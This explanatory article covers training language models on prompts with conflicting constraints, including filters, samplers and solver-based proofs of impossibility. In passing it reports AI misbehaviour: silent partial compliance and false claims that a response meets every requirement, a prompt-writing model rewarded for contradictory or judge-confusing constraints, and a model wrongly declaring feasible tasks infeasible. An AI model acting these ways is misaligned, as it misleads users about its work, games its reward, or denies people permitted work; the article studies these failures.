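# Training language models on prompts whose constraints cannot all be met

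## What makes a set of constraints impossible, and why train on one?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Many prompts include constraints, which are explicit requirements for the form of the reply, such as a word count, a layout, or a term that must appear. Sometimes a user asks for constraints that no reply could meet together, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten. The model will still reply, and how it replies depends on how its developers trained it. They can include impossible prompts in the training data so that the model learns to notice the conflict and address it openly.

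### Constraints and verifiers

Much of the research uses constraints that a computer can check. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that uses 25 types of these constraints. "Write 450 to 500 words" qualified, but "write in a funny tone" did not, because readers will disagree about what is funny.

The *IFEval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a model-testing package, shows one item in full. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The item also stores three identifiers (no commas, number of highlighted sections, number of words) and the values for the last two, 3 and "at least 300". Each identifier points to a verifier, which in IFEval is always a short program that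 takes the response and returns pass or fail. Other researchers use a second language model as the judge, which lets them check more kinds of constraints but introduces the judge's mistakes.

Programs also make mistakes when checking responses. If a prompt requires the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts part of it in bold, a plain text match fails a response that most people would pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score. It removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. This wrongly passes some responses, such as one that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

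IFEval also measures success in two ways, as the share of constraints met and as the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. In late 2023, GPT-4 met 84% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 77% of the prompts. On an impossible prompt, the score by prompt is always zero, but the score by constraint can still be fairly high.

### What training does with a prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, one of three methods that matter here, the developer supplies a prompt with a finished response and trains the model to be more likely to write that response. A person or another model has to decide beforehand what a good response is.

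Preference training needs two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Neither response has to be perfect, so the method can be used even when no response can meet every constraint.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) is an example in which the scores come from deterministic programs much like IFEval's. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, use a judging model instead. It gives each of a prompt's K constraints a 1 or a 0, and the reward is the average:

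reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four attempts at the Count of Tripoli summary meet three, two, two and one of its constraints, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, with a mean of 2/3. Training pushes the model towards the first attempt and away from the last, while the middle two have no effect. Because only the comparison counts, an impossible prompt still trains the model, in a direction that depends on what the scorer rewards.

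### A definition of conflict

Each constraint c divides all possible responses into those that meet it and those that do not. Write A(c) for the set that meets it. A prompt with constraints c₁ to cₙ is satisfiable if at least one response lies in all of these sets. The constraints conflict if none does:

A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ) = ∅

Constraints that seem to conflict often don't meet this standard. Zhou and colleagues explain that they could not combine constraints at random because some might conflict. Their example is a limit of 5 paragraphs with a request for less than 20 words. These two constraints do not strictly conflict, because five paragraphs of three words each come to 15 words.

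The running example from here on is a prompt for a product notice with four constraints:

- exactly 5 sentences
- at least 12 words in each sentence
- at most 50 words in total
- the word "warranty" somewhere in the text

Five sentences of at least 12 words each need at least 60 words, but the limit is 50, so no notice can meet all four constraints. Any two of the three length constraints can still be met together. Without the word limit, the notice could have five sentences of 12 words. Without the minimum sentence length, five sentences of 10 words would fit within 50. Without the required number of sentences, four sentences of 12 words would total 48. A check that tested only pairs of constraints would therefore miss the conflict.

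*Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a set of constraints that cannot all be met together, but that can be met if any one of them is removed. The definition applies to any kind of constraint, as long as there is a way to decide whether a given set can be satisfied. For prompts, "minimal conflicting set" is a plainer name. In the running example, this set consists of the three length constraints. The "warranty" constraint is not in it, because the notice would still be impossible without that constraint. Adding constraints would not help either, because each new one can only shrink the set of acceptable responses.

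A prompt may contain more than one minimal conflicting set. If the user also asked for the notice in all capitals and in all lowercase, those two constraints would form another, and fixing the word limit would no longer be enough. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, compare naming one such set to explaining why a sieve leaks by pointing at a single hole. Making a prompt satisfiable requires removing at least one constraint from every minimal conflicting set.

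The largest satisfiable subset is the biggest group of constraints that a single response can meet in full. It is easy to confuse with a group to which no other constraint can be added. If a prompt forbids the letter "e" and requires the words "telephone" and "message", a response that obeys the ban can include neither word, so the ban alone is a group that cannot grow. The two required words form a larger group, which is the largest satisfiable subset. In the product notice, three subsets tie for largest, each containing "warranty" and two of the three length constraints. Subset size therefore cannot be used to determine which length constraint the user would most willingly give up.

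Every conflicting prompt also has a feasible twin, which differs from it only by the smallest change that makes the constraints satisfiable. In this example, the twin raises the word limit from 50 to 60. A limit of 59 would still be impossible to meet, and a limit of 60 allows only one pattern, five sentences of 12 words each. The two prompts look almost the same but call for different behaviour, so a model that objects to both has not calculated whether the required words fit within the limit.

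### Contradictory, unlucky, unanswerable or just hard

Some constraints directly contradict each other. The prompts in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) give as examples "Respond in English" against "Respond in French", and an order to use markdown formatting against an order to use none. Other conflicts take some reasoning to see. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) pairs a rule that the last word of each sentence must open the next one with a rule that no word may appear twice. Any response of two or more sentences breaks one of the rules. A single sentence can satisfy both, so the prompt must also require at least two sentences to make the constraints impossible.

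Other constraints are compatible for most values and conflict for a few. The product notice is of this type. With s sentences, a minimum of m words in each and a limit of W words in total, the length constraints conflict exactly when s × m is greater than W. Vasileva's prompt generator does nearly the same check, rejecting requests for 6 sentences of at least 10 words in a 50-word text. It also rejects requests for a three-sentence response whose sentence initials must spell a five-letter word. A list of forbidden pairs of constraint types could not identify these conflicts, because the types are compatible and the conflicts depend only on the numbers.

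A request can also be impossible because of the material supplied with it. Suppose a user pastes in a customer review and asks for a summary quoting its three complaints about the battery, but the review contains only one. The request is coherent and would work for a different review. Vasileva gives a version that a program can check, in which the prompt lists a rabbit, a raccoon, a raven, a rooster, a ram and a robin to put in order, and forbids the letter "r". Each constraint is easy to meet with other animals. To detect this kind of conflict, a verifier or a model has to read the supplied material as well as the constraints.

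The last category is the soft conflict, in which the constraints can be met together but models rarely manage it. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints, after discarding combinations that the generator's checks found to be impossible. The prompts with eight constraints were soft conflicts. On these, the models met an individual constraint about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that constraints are impossible. While designing the test, Vasileva also tried a rule that words must alternate between short and long, but dropped it after no pilot response passed in three successive versions. The rule can be followed, though. "No machine is perfect" alternates well enough, and a patient writer could continue in that style. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term "conflict score" for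 how often a model breaks at least one of a pair of constraints. This score measures how hard the pair is to meet and doesn't show whether meeting both is possible.

Models confuse the two as well. GPT-5.2 failed the rule that forbids a letter 493 times, and Vasileva classed 443 of those failures as responses that declared the task infeasible. Most of the prompts in the test were satisfiable, so many of those declarations were probably wrong. When the Llama models failed the same rule, they never called the task infeasible; they attempted the text and used the letter.

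Vague constraints do not belong in any of these groups. Whether "The email must be brief" clashes with "150–200 words" depends on what the user means by brief. In *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, annotators rewrote pairs like this one until the conflict was beyond dispute. That seems the right policy for training, since a model cannot learn to recognise impossibility from prompts on which people would disagree.

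### Why train on conflicts

*AgentHabit* (2026), a catalogue of how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes four responses to an infeasible request like the product notice. The agent may explain that the request is infeasible and stop, or explain this and offer a feasible alternative. It may also carry out a changed version of the request without saying so, or make the request look satisfied by breaking constraints without disclosing it. The first two responses involve flagging, which means telling the user that the constraints conflict, with or without a draft. The other two usually amount to silent partial compliance, in which the response meets some constraints and does not mention that it broke others. If the model adds "This notice meets all your requirements", it has also made a false compliance claim.

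If the model doesn't mention a conflict, the user may have no other way of finding out. He and colleagues argue that people who write long instructions can introduce conflicts by accident, and that if the model simply answers, they may not realise that their constraints clashed or that the response falls short. Five sentences of ten words, one of them mentioning the warranty, would make a readable notice but break the 12-word minimum in every sentence. The user would learn this only by counting words, which few people do when the text looks fine. Perhaps the user meant 60 words, not 50. If the model had added one line explaining that five sentences of at least 12 words need at least 60 words, the user could have corrected the number and got the notice they wanted.

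## How often do synthetic prompts conflict by accident, and what happens to them?

Most prompts for training models on constraints are synthetic. A program or a language model takes an ordinary request and adds constraints to it. This process doesn't guarantee that the constraints can all be met at once, so some of the prompts are impossible to satisfy. Their developers usually try to find those prompts and discard them.

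### How quickly random combinations fail

Vasileva gives the clearest numbers. The generator for Vasileva's test picks constraint types at random from a pool of 36, fills in their values (such as a word count or a forbidden letter) from fixed ranges, and passes the result to a compatibility checker. If the checker finds a conflict, the generator draws again. Vasileva estimated the share of rejected draws from 200,000 samples for each draw size.

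| Constraints in the prompt | Pairs of constraints | Share the checker rejects | Prediction if 6.2% of pairs conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The last column comes from a simple model that Vasileva does not use, but which explains why the rates climb so fast. A prompt with k constraints contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is

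1 − (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2)

Setting p, the chance that any two constraints conflict, to 6.2% reproduces the conflict rate for prompts with four constraints and comes within about a percentage point of all the other rates. At that value, roughly one pair in sixteen conflicts, which is enough to put at least one conflict in four out of five prompts with eight constraints.

The checker is a list of hand-written rules. It always rejects nine pairs of constraint types, such as steadily rising sentence lengths with alternating long and short sentences. Twelve more rules reject constraints about sentences, tables and lists when the whole response must be a single JSON object (a data format built from labelled fields). The other 14 rules depend on the constraints' values. They include the checks on word totals and sentence initials mentioned earlier. Others reject three paragraphs of at least two sentences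 each when the text must have exactly five sentences, a forbidden letter that occurs in a required word, and a text of exactly 50 words whose word count must also be divisible by 7.

These rates only approximate how often the constraints truly conflict. One of the nine blocked pairs combines a ban on repeating any word with a requirement to include the phrase "This text contains exactly N words" with the correct number. Vasileva blocks it on the grounds that the phrase repeats common words, but "This text contains exactly 6 words" meets both constraints. Other rejections come from the verifiers. The code that counts sentences finds none in a JSON object, even though a field could hold several.

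The rates are also probably lower than a developer would see with an unscreened pool, because Vasileva had already chosen the constraints to combine well. One candidate required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. That fixed the number, length and order of the sentences and clashed with many other constraint types, so Vasileva replaced it with a looser rule.

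### Choosing values that fit

Rejecting whole prompts is wasteful when a different number would have solved the problem. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* describes a sampler that adjusts the values instead. The IBM team behind it removed the constraints from 538 IFEval prompts and gave each remaining request ten new ones, from a pool of 26 types. They call the resulting test set ScaledIF. For each request, the sampler works like this:

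1. Draw a constraint type at random from those not yet drawn.
2. Work out which values the constraints already on the list leave open for it.
3. Draw values within those limits and add the constraint to the list.
4. If no values fit, drop this type and draw another.
5. Stop when the list has ten constraints.

The sampler allows ten words per paragraph, so if the list already requires at least three paragraphs, any word count it draws next must be 30 or more. If the list requires the word "battery", the sampler won't forbid that word. Afterwards the team shuffled the constraints and deleted some at random to make easier versions of each prompt, with eight, six, four and two constraints.

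Even with this method, the team removed three of IFEval's instruction types (a required language, all capitals and all lowercase) because they were too hard to combine with the rest.

The limits are also more cautious than logic requires. Ten words per paragraph rules out five paragraphs in under 20 words, although such a text is possible. The sampler's only limit on three constraints together has an even larger margin:

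words ≥ (sentences + 3) × (words per sentence + 3)

For the product notice, which has five sentences of at least 12 words each, this gives a lowest limit of 8 × 15 = 120 words. The sampler would therefore never produce the impossible version, with its limit of 50, or the feasible twin, with its limit of 60. That does no harm in a test of ordinary compliance, but the sampled prompts would include no cases near the boundary between possible and impossible.

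### Scoring the soft conflicts that remain

After removing contradictions in this way, the IBM team still expected to find soft conflicts, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They built a score for these. For each prompt, they took every pair of its constraints, attached only that pair to the original request, and had a model write several responses. The conflict count c_ij is the number of responses that broke constraint i, constraint j or both. The score for a prompt with k constraints adds up the counts and divides by k:

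score = (sum of c_ij over all i ≠ j) / k

With Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, the average score rose from 0.24 for two constraints to 0.67 for four, 1.17 for six, 1.59 for eight and 2.03 for ten. The team takes this as evidence that models comply less as the list grows partly because of tension between constraints.

Most of that rise follows from the formula, though. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so it has k(k − 1) terms, and dividing by k leaves k − 1 times the average conflict count. Dividing 0.24 by 1, 0.67 by 3, 1.17 by 5, 1.59 by 7 and 2.03 by 9 gives averages between 0.22 and 0.24. Long prompts contain more pairs, but the typical pair is no harder than in a short prompt.

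It is also doubtful that the score measures conflict, because a constraint that the model often fails on its own raises the count of every pair that includes it. With two constraints per prompt, Llama-70B met 88% of them. If its failures were unrelated, it would break at least one constraint in a pair 1 − 0.88² = 23% of the time. That is almost exactly the average count, assuming the counts are shares of responses, as their size suggests. Vasileva tested for interference more directly by measuring whether failures on two constraints tend to occur together. Across 601 pairs, the average correlation was only 0.067. The strongest correlations came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences, since getting that feature wrong breaks both constraints.

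The score predicts compliance to some extent. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, its correlation with the share of constraints met, after the model rewrites its response, was −0.79 for two constraints and −0.37 for ten. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with two constraints the score comes from repeated attempts at essentially the same prompt. The paper offers two explanations for the weaker correlation at ten. Models may struggle with long lists whatever the list contains, and some conflicts may involve three constraints, which a score built from pairs cannot detect. Its example of a three-constraint conflict is a limit on words, a limit on sentences and a limit on words per sentence, the same combination as in the product notice.

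### Rewarding a model for writing hard prompts

Accidental conflicts are more dangerous when the model writing the prompts is also being trained. Ren and colleagues' system, SEIF, starts with two copies of the same model. One, the Instructor, adds constraints to simple requests, and the other, the Follower, learns to meet them. Two frozen copies of the latest Follower serve as the Filter, which looks for conflicting or meaningless prompts, and the Judger, which checks which constraints each response meets.

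The Follower's reward is the share of constraints it meets. The Instructor's reward is the reverse:

- 1 − (share of constraints the Follower met), if the Filter accepts the prompt
- 0, if the Filter rejects it

The aim is to keep the prompts slightly beyond what the Follower can do. If the Follower meets two constraints out of five, the Instructor gets a reward of 0.6, and the reward for the same prompt shrinks as the Follower improves. Without a Filter, contradictory prompts would be the safest way for the Instructor to get a high reward, because the reward would stay high however good the Follower became. For example, if a prompt required a reply entirely in English, entirely in French, entirely in German, entirely in Spanish and entirely in Japanese, the Follower could meet at most one of the five constraints, so the Instructor would get at least 0.8 every time. Ren and colleagues even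 include "contradictory constraints" in the list of constraint types they suggest to the Instructor, with a five-character quotation of 1000 words as the example.

The Filter is a language model with a long prompt. The prompt tells it to report a conflict only when it can show a logical contradiction, and lists five kinds:

- one property must take two values, such as all lowercase with an uppercase word
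- two structures cannot coexist, such as one sentence and three paragraphs
- the language rules exclude each other
- a fixed phrase breaks a rule about capitals or symbols
- the response must take more items from the source text than it contains, without adding new ones

Tight word limits and difficult content do not count as conflicts. One worked example in the prompt is a request for a book review in under 100 words with three plot points and two character studies, and the correct answer is "no conflict".

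Ren and colleagues tested the Filter on 400 prompts, half of which annotators had edited to contain a conflict. It was right about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Judger agreed with human annotators on 73% to 74% of its decisions. When it wrongly marks a constraint as broken, it raises the Instructor's reward, so the Instructor may also be rewarded for writing vague constraints that confuse the Judger.

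At 80% accuracy, the Filter lets a fair number of conflicting prompts through. Suppose the Instructor writes 1,000 prompts, of which 300 conflict, and the Filter classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It removes 240 of the conflicting prompts and keeps 60. It keeps 560 of the 700 others and wrongly removes 140. Of the 620 prompts that remain, 60 conflict, or about 10%.

This figure depends on the Filter's accuracy on each kind of prompt and on the share of prompts that conflicted before filtering, neither of which is known. Ren and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for conflicting and sound prompts. If the Filter were right on 70% of conflicting prompts and 90% of sound ones, its test score would still be 80%, but 12.5% of the retained prompts would conflict. The starting share matters more. If 82% of the prompts conflicted, as in Vasileva's random draws of eight constraints, a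 filter with 80% accuracy on both kinds would leave a set in which 53% of prompts conflict.

Training could increase the number of conflicts that the Filter misses, because the Instructor gets a good reward for those and none for conflicts that the Filter catches. Ren and colleagues found that the Filter's accuracy stayed stable over three rounds, but they measured it on conflicts that annotators had written. They do not report its accuracy on the Instructor's own conflicts, which is more important.

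Still, a mediocre filter was much better than none. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 78.6 with the full system, but only to 75.4 without the Filter. On CFBench, which also tests instructions with many constraints, the score rose from 47 to 51 with the Filter and fell to 45 without it. Some of the damage may have come from meaningless prompts, which the Filter also removes, and some from the Instructor gradually generating more conflicting prompts when nothing stopped it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a fixed 10% of conflicting prompts would do.

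### Why checking pairs is not enough

The product notice would probably pass the SEIF Filter. The Filter's prompt correctly defines a conflict as a case where no output can meet every constraint, but then tells the model to report one only if "at least one pair of constraints is formally mutually exclusive". The notice has no such pair, because its three length constraints conflict only when taken together. A Filter that followed its instructions literally would class this as a tight word limit and accept the prompt. The Instructor's reward would also encourage this kind of mistake.

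Both rule-based methods catch this case because their designers anticipated it. Vasileva's checker multiplies sentences by words per sentence, and ScaledIF's sampler has the limit with the large margin. Neither has a general way to find conflicts among three or more constraints. For example, the linking rule, which requires the last word of each sentence to open the next, conflicts with a ban on repeated words once the prompt requires at least two sentences. Vasileva's design notes list only two constraint types that can clash with the linking rule, and both concern the first letters of sentences. A prompt with the linking rule, the ban and an exact count of four sentences would apparently pass the checker, although no response could satisfy it.

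Writing more rules helps only up to a point, because someone has to check which combinations of constraints conflict, and the number of combinations rises quickly as they get larger. A pool of 36 constraint types has 630 pairs, 7,140 groups of three and 58,905 groups of four, though most of these groups are harmless.

### Filters in other pipelines

Some teams ask a model to judge the prompt, as SEIF does. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dimensional Constraint Framework for Evaluating and Improving Instruction Following*, add one or two constraints at a time, check for conflicts after each addition, and discard the prompt if the new constraints clash with the old ones. This produced 7,906 training prompts. Checking at each step shows which addition caused a conflict, though the final prompts don't record the conflict.

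Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, also use a model to remove contradictory prompts, but they keep some conflicts on purpose. In part of their data, the user adds constraints over several turns of a conversation, and newer constraints take priority over older ones. This rule can't resolve a conflict within a single request, such as the product notice.

Another approach is to test whether a model can satisfy the prompt. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. For one stage, they created 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each and had a larger "teacher" model write a Python verifier for every constraint. They dropped a prompt if the teacher failed to produce a passing response in four attempts, or if the model in training passed more than 80% of the time, since it had little left to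 learn from that prompt.

The four-attempt rule has an advantage over asking a model's opinion. If the verifiers are correct, a response that passes all of them proves that the constraints are compatible. No response to an impossible prompt can pass, so the rule removes every conflict, including those among three or more constraints that no one anticipated. It also removes prompts whose verifiers are so broken that no response can pass.

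However, four failed attempts don't prove that a prompt's constraints conflict. If the teacher passes a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the chance of discarding it is (1 − p)⁴. That chance is 6% for a prompt the teacher passes half the time, 66% at a pass rate of 10%, and 79% at 5.7%, the average rate at which Vasileva's models met all of eight constraints. The discarded prompts therefore include both true and soft conflicts, with nothing to distinguish them.

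*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a test of constraints in long conversations, combines both approaches. The researchers pair each set of three constraints with 100 tasks and have three models judge the results. They keep a set only if, for at least 70% of the tasks, all three judges agree that the constraints do not conflict and, again for at least 70%, that a sampled answer meets all three constraints. The second test is more convincing, even though models rather than programs check the answers. In a separate check with answers deliberately written to break a constraint, each judge wrongly passed fewer than 2%. But this filter too excludes constraints that are compatible but hard to meet.

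### What discarding costs

Discarding conflicting prompts makes sense when the goal is ordinary compliance, and the SEIF results suggest that it helps. But it means the model isn't deliberately trained to handle impossible requests. Filters miss a few conflicting prompts, and training treats these like any other prompt, rewarding whichever response breaks the fewest constraints. A response gets no credit for pointing out the conflict.

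Feasible prompts close to the boundary tend to disappear as well. ScaledIF's margins exclude them, and the four-attempt rule removes many that the teacher often fails. A model needs such prompts to learn to tell a tight word limit from an impossible one. The mix of constraints changes too. Only about 2% of Vasileva's draws of 12 constraints survive, and they contain fewer of the types that restrict a text in several ways at once, which are the most likely to cause problems when a user combines them.

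Some of the prompts these pipelines discard would be useful for teaching a model about conflicts. Those that fail four attempts are poor material because many of them can be satisfied. Vasileva's checker is more promising because it rejects each prompt under a specific rule, and a rule such as "sentences times minimum words exceeds the word count" also explains why the prompt is impossible. If the faulty rules were removed, the same code could collect conflicting prompts and record the reason for each. Vasileva deliberately built 444 impossible prompts, but used them only to test models.

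## How can a prompt be built so that its impossibility is certain?

Wrong labels do more harm when prompts are meant to teach a model about conflicts than when a filter wrongly discards a few prompts. Each wrong label trains the model either to object to a request it could have met or to overlook a real conflict. To build a conflicting prompt, developers can have a language model write an opposing constraint and ask people to check it, fill in a template already proved impossible to satisfy, or turn the constraints into formulas and run a solver on them. Only templates and solvers provide a proof of impossibility, but model-written conflicts can involve tone and content as well as length.

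### Conflicts written by a model and checked by people

To build ConInstruct, He and colleagues put together 100 short requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to general questions. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add six types of constraints to each request: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The expanded prompts average 139 words.

Next, GPT-4o took constraints from each expanded prompt and wrote a contradictory constraint for each one. Six of the nine types of conflict paired two constraints of the same type, such as exactly five paragraphs and at most four. The other three paired a required phrase with a keyword, content or style constraint. For example, a ban on the word "unforgettable" conflicts with the required opening "Embark on an unforgettable journey".

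Two annotators corrected the results. They fixed unreasonable constraints, wrote conflicts for missing types and revised any conflict that a reader could dispute, such as the clash between "150–200 words" and "brief". A third annotator then removed whatever still seemed unreasonable. This left 100 conflicts for each of seven types, 94 between phrases and content, and 70 between phrases and style. He et al. added each new constraint to the end of its prompt, which gave 864 prompts with one conflict each.

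ConInstruct counts these conflicts as pairs, but some involve more than two constraints. One example asks for "exactly five paragraphs" of at least 80 words each, with a limit of 300 words in total. Five such paragraphs need at least 400 words, so the constraints conflict. This conflict has the same three parts as the one in the product notice. A training record should list the parts separately, because the user could resolve the conflict by changing any of them.

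The human check is important because automatic methods often report conflicts that aren't there. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examines the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. An automatic rule flagged 28 conflicts in these files, but one of the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed only 16. In one confirmed case, a file had instructions to create new components in two different directories. At that error rate, 43% of the conflict labels in a training set would be wrong.

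It also helps to check whether a constraint can be opposed at all. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests this on prompts written for real agents. The model first discards any instruction it cannot match to a specific passage in the prompt. For each remaining instruction, it decides whether someone could write a meaningful opposing one. "Indent with four spaces" would pass, because two spaces is a reasonable alternative. "Don't introduce new bugs" would probably fail, because nobody would seriously ask for the reverse.

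For each instruction chosen from those that pass, Claude Opus 4.6 writes one to four alternatives that are incompatible with the original and with each other, along with a way to verify each one. It then checks whether a new instruction also conflicts with an unrelated part of the prompt, and whether the whole set has become infeasible. An instruction that fails gets one rewrite, and the researchers drop it if the rewrite fails too. In their dataset, every instruction in a conflict has a priority number that determines which one to follow, and an unintended conflict would spoil the test. It would do similar damage in a training set of impossible prompts, because the supposedly feasible twin, made by repairing the intended conflict, would still be impossible for an unrecorded reason.

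To avoid any unintended conflicts in their coding tasks, the same researchers wrote 12 groups of style rules by hand, chosen so that only rules from the same group can conflict. One group covers indentation with two spaces, four spaces or tabs.

### Templates with a proof

Vasileva required a logical proof for every type of impossible prompt in the test. Direct contradictions are the easiest to prove. One prompt bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone", which contains that letter.

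Other conflicts depend on the values filled into the template. In one template, the last words of the sentences must start with the letters of a hidden word, in order, and the response must avoid a certain letter. Suppose the hidden word is SPARK and the banned letter is "r". The last word of the fourth sentence must then start with "r", which breaks the ban. If the banned letter were "m", a writer could meet both constraints. The prompt is therefore impossible whenever the banned letter occurs in the hidden word, and it can be turned into a feasible twin by banning a letter that doesn't.

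Vasileva also hid the "telephone" contradiction among two, four or six compatible constraints, for a total of four, six or eight. The extra constraints don't affect the proof, but they make the conflict harder to notice. The developer also has to check that the remaining constraints can all be met once the ban on "e" is removed.

The number of these prompts is unclear. Vasileva reports 444 impossible prompts, made up of 19 types with three topics each, but 19 × 3 is 57. One appendix divides the full test of 4,527 prompts into 4,470 ordinary ones and 57 impossible ones. A later analysis covers only 4,083 ordinary prompts, and the 387 it leaves out plus the 57 impossible ones add up to 444.

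The most likely explanation is that 387 prompts passed the compatibility checker as satisfiable and Vasileva later reclassified them as impossible. The paper doesn't say so, but it describes 389 of the 444 as having many constraints that cannot all be met, though no two directly contradict each other. If this explanation is right, about 9% of the prompts that the checker passed were impossible, and the short proofs apply only to the 57 that Vasileva designed by hand, so those 57 are the ones to copy.

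### Proving a conflict with a solver

A constraint solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To use one on the product notice, let s be the number of sentences, W the total number of words and k the number of times "warranty" appears. Any notice has at least one sentence and at least one word in each, and "warranty" cannot appear more often than there are words:

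s ≥ 1, W ≥ s, 0 ≤ k ≤ W

The four constraints become:

- A (exactly 5 sentences): s = 5
- B (at least 12 words in each sentence): W ≥ 12s
- C (at most 50 words in total): W ≤ 50
- D (the word "warranty"): k ≥ 1

B replaces the individual sentence lengths with their total. This doesn't change which values of W and s are possible, because whenever W is at least 12s, the words can be divided so that every sentence has 12 or more. A and B give W ≥ 60, while C gives W ≤ 50. No value of W satisfies both, so no notice can meet all four constraints.

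The solver can also identify which constraints are responsible. It usually returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be met together. The core is not always minimal. *ProofPulse* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing proofs about computer programs, reports that cores from the widely used solver Z3 can include unnecessary constraints. Removing these reduced one group of the tool's false positives from 24 to 21. In the product notice, an unnecessary constraint in the core could lead a model to tell the user, wrongly, that the word "warranty" was part of the problem.

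Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, uses a simple procedure called deletion filtering to get a minimal set. It removes one constraint at a time and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest are still impossible, the constraint wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. If they become satisfiable, the constraint goes back in. For the product notice, this takes four checks:

| Constraint removed | Can one notice meet the rest? | Result |
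|---|---|---|
| A, exactly 5 sentences | Yes, with 4 sentences and 48 words | Put A back |
| B, at least 12 words in each | Yes, with 5 sentences and 50 words | Put B back |
| C, at most 50 words | Yes, with 5 sentences and 60 words | Put C back |
| D, the word "warranty" | No, because A and B need 60 words and C allows 50 | Leave D out |

The result is A, B and C, the minimal conflicting set.

When a prompt has several minimal conflicting sets, this procedure finds only one. If the user also wanted the notice in all capitals and in all lowercase, removing A would still leave an impossible prompt, so A would stay out, as would B, C and D. The procedure would return only the two constraints on capitals. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2017) gives an algorithm that finds the sets one by one and can stop at any time, which is useful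 because the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (Bendík, Beneš and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier algorithm that also finds the groups of constraints that can be met together but not with any further constraint added. Prompts are small enough that a program can check every subset of their constraints, since even twelve constraints have only 4,096 subsets.

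Another option is to start with a satisfiable prompt and add one constraint that makes it impossible. Every minimal conflicting set must then include the new constraint, because the others can be met together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar check to find contradictions in a model's answers to a series of questions. It runs a solver after each answer and looks for a core as soon as the answers become inconsistent.

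### Finding the feasible twin

To find the twin, the developer replaces the limit of 50 with an unknown, L, and has the solver find the smallest L for which the constraints can all be met, which is 5 × 12 = 60. The developer could also keep the limit of 50 and lower either the minimum sentence length from 12 words to 10 or the number of sentences from five to four.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how we measure them. One sentence is a smaller number than two words or ten words, but it is a fifth of the required sentences, while two words is only a sixth of the minimum sentence length. So a developer should first decide which constraint to change, then find the smallest change to it. The twin used here changes the word limit.

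The solver shows only that suitable lengths exist. It doesn't show that anyone can write a sensible notice with them, so each twin should come with a response that meets its constraints. This one has five sentences of exactly 12 words:

> This kettle comes with a full warranty that covers every electrical fault. Please keep your receipt because our repair team will ask for it. Do not put the base in water or clean it with bleach. Empty the kettle after each use so that scale does not form. Call the number on the box if anything stops working as expected.

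The response also tests the verifiers, which should pass it under the 60-word limit and fail it under the original limit of 50.

### When the formulas don't match the text

A solver's proof applies to the formulas it is given, which can differ from the request. Sarkar had language models translate 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into a formal language. The main model's first translations led to the right answer for every problem in six of the seven categories, but all failed in the seventh, duty scheduling. In one example, the solver reported that a solvable roster for six workers over five days was impossible because the model had made the last day's staffing requirement stricter than the text did.

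The duty schedules needed constraints on totals across the whole roster, much as a word limit applies to a whole notice. A developer generating prompts can avoid translating English into formulas. The program can choose the numbers first, build the formulas from them and put the same numbers into fixed English sentences. Someone still has to check that each sentence template matches its formula, but only once.

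*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a travel planner that turns a request in ordinary language into code for the solver Z3. If no plan is possible, the planner extracts the unsatisfiable core, and a language model uses it to suggest how the traveller could change the request. This is close to what a developer would want for the product notice, but the planner's constraints apply to flights and similar arrangements, not to the text of the response.

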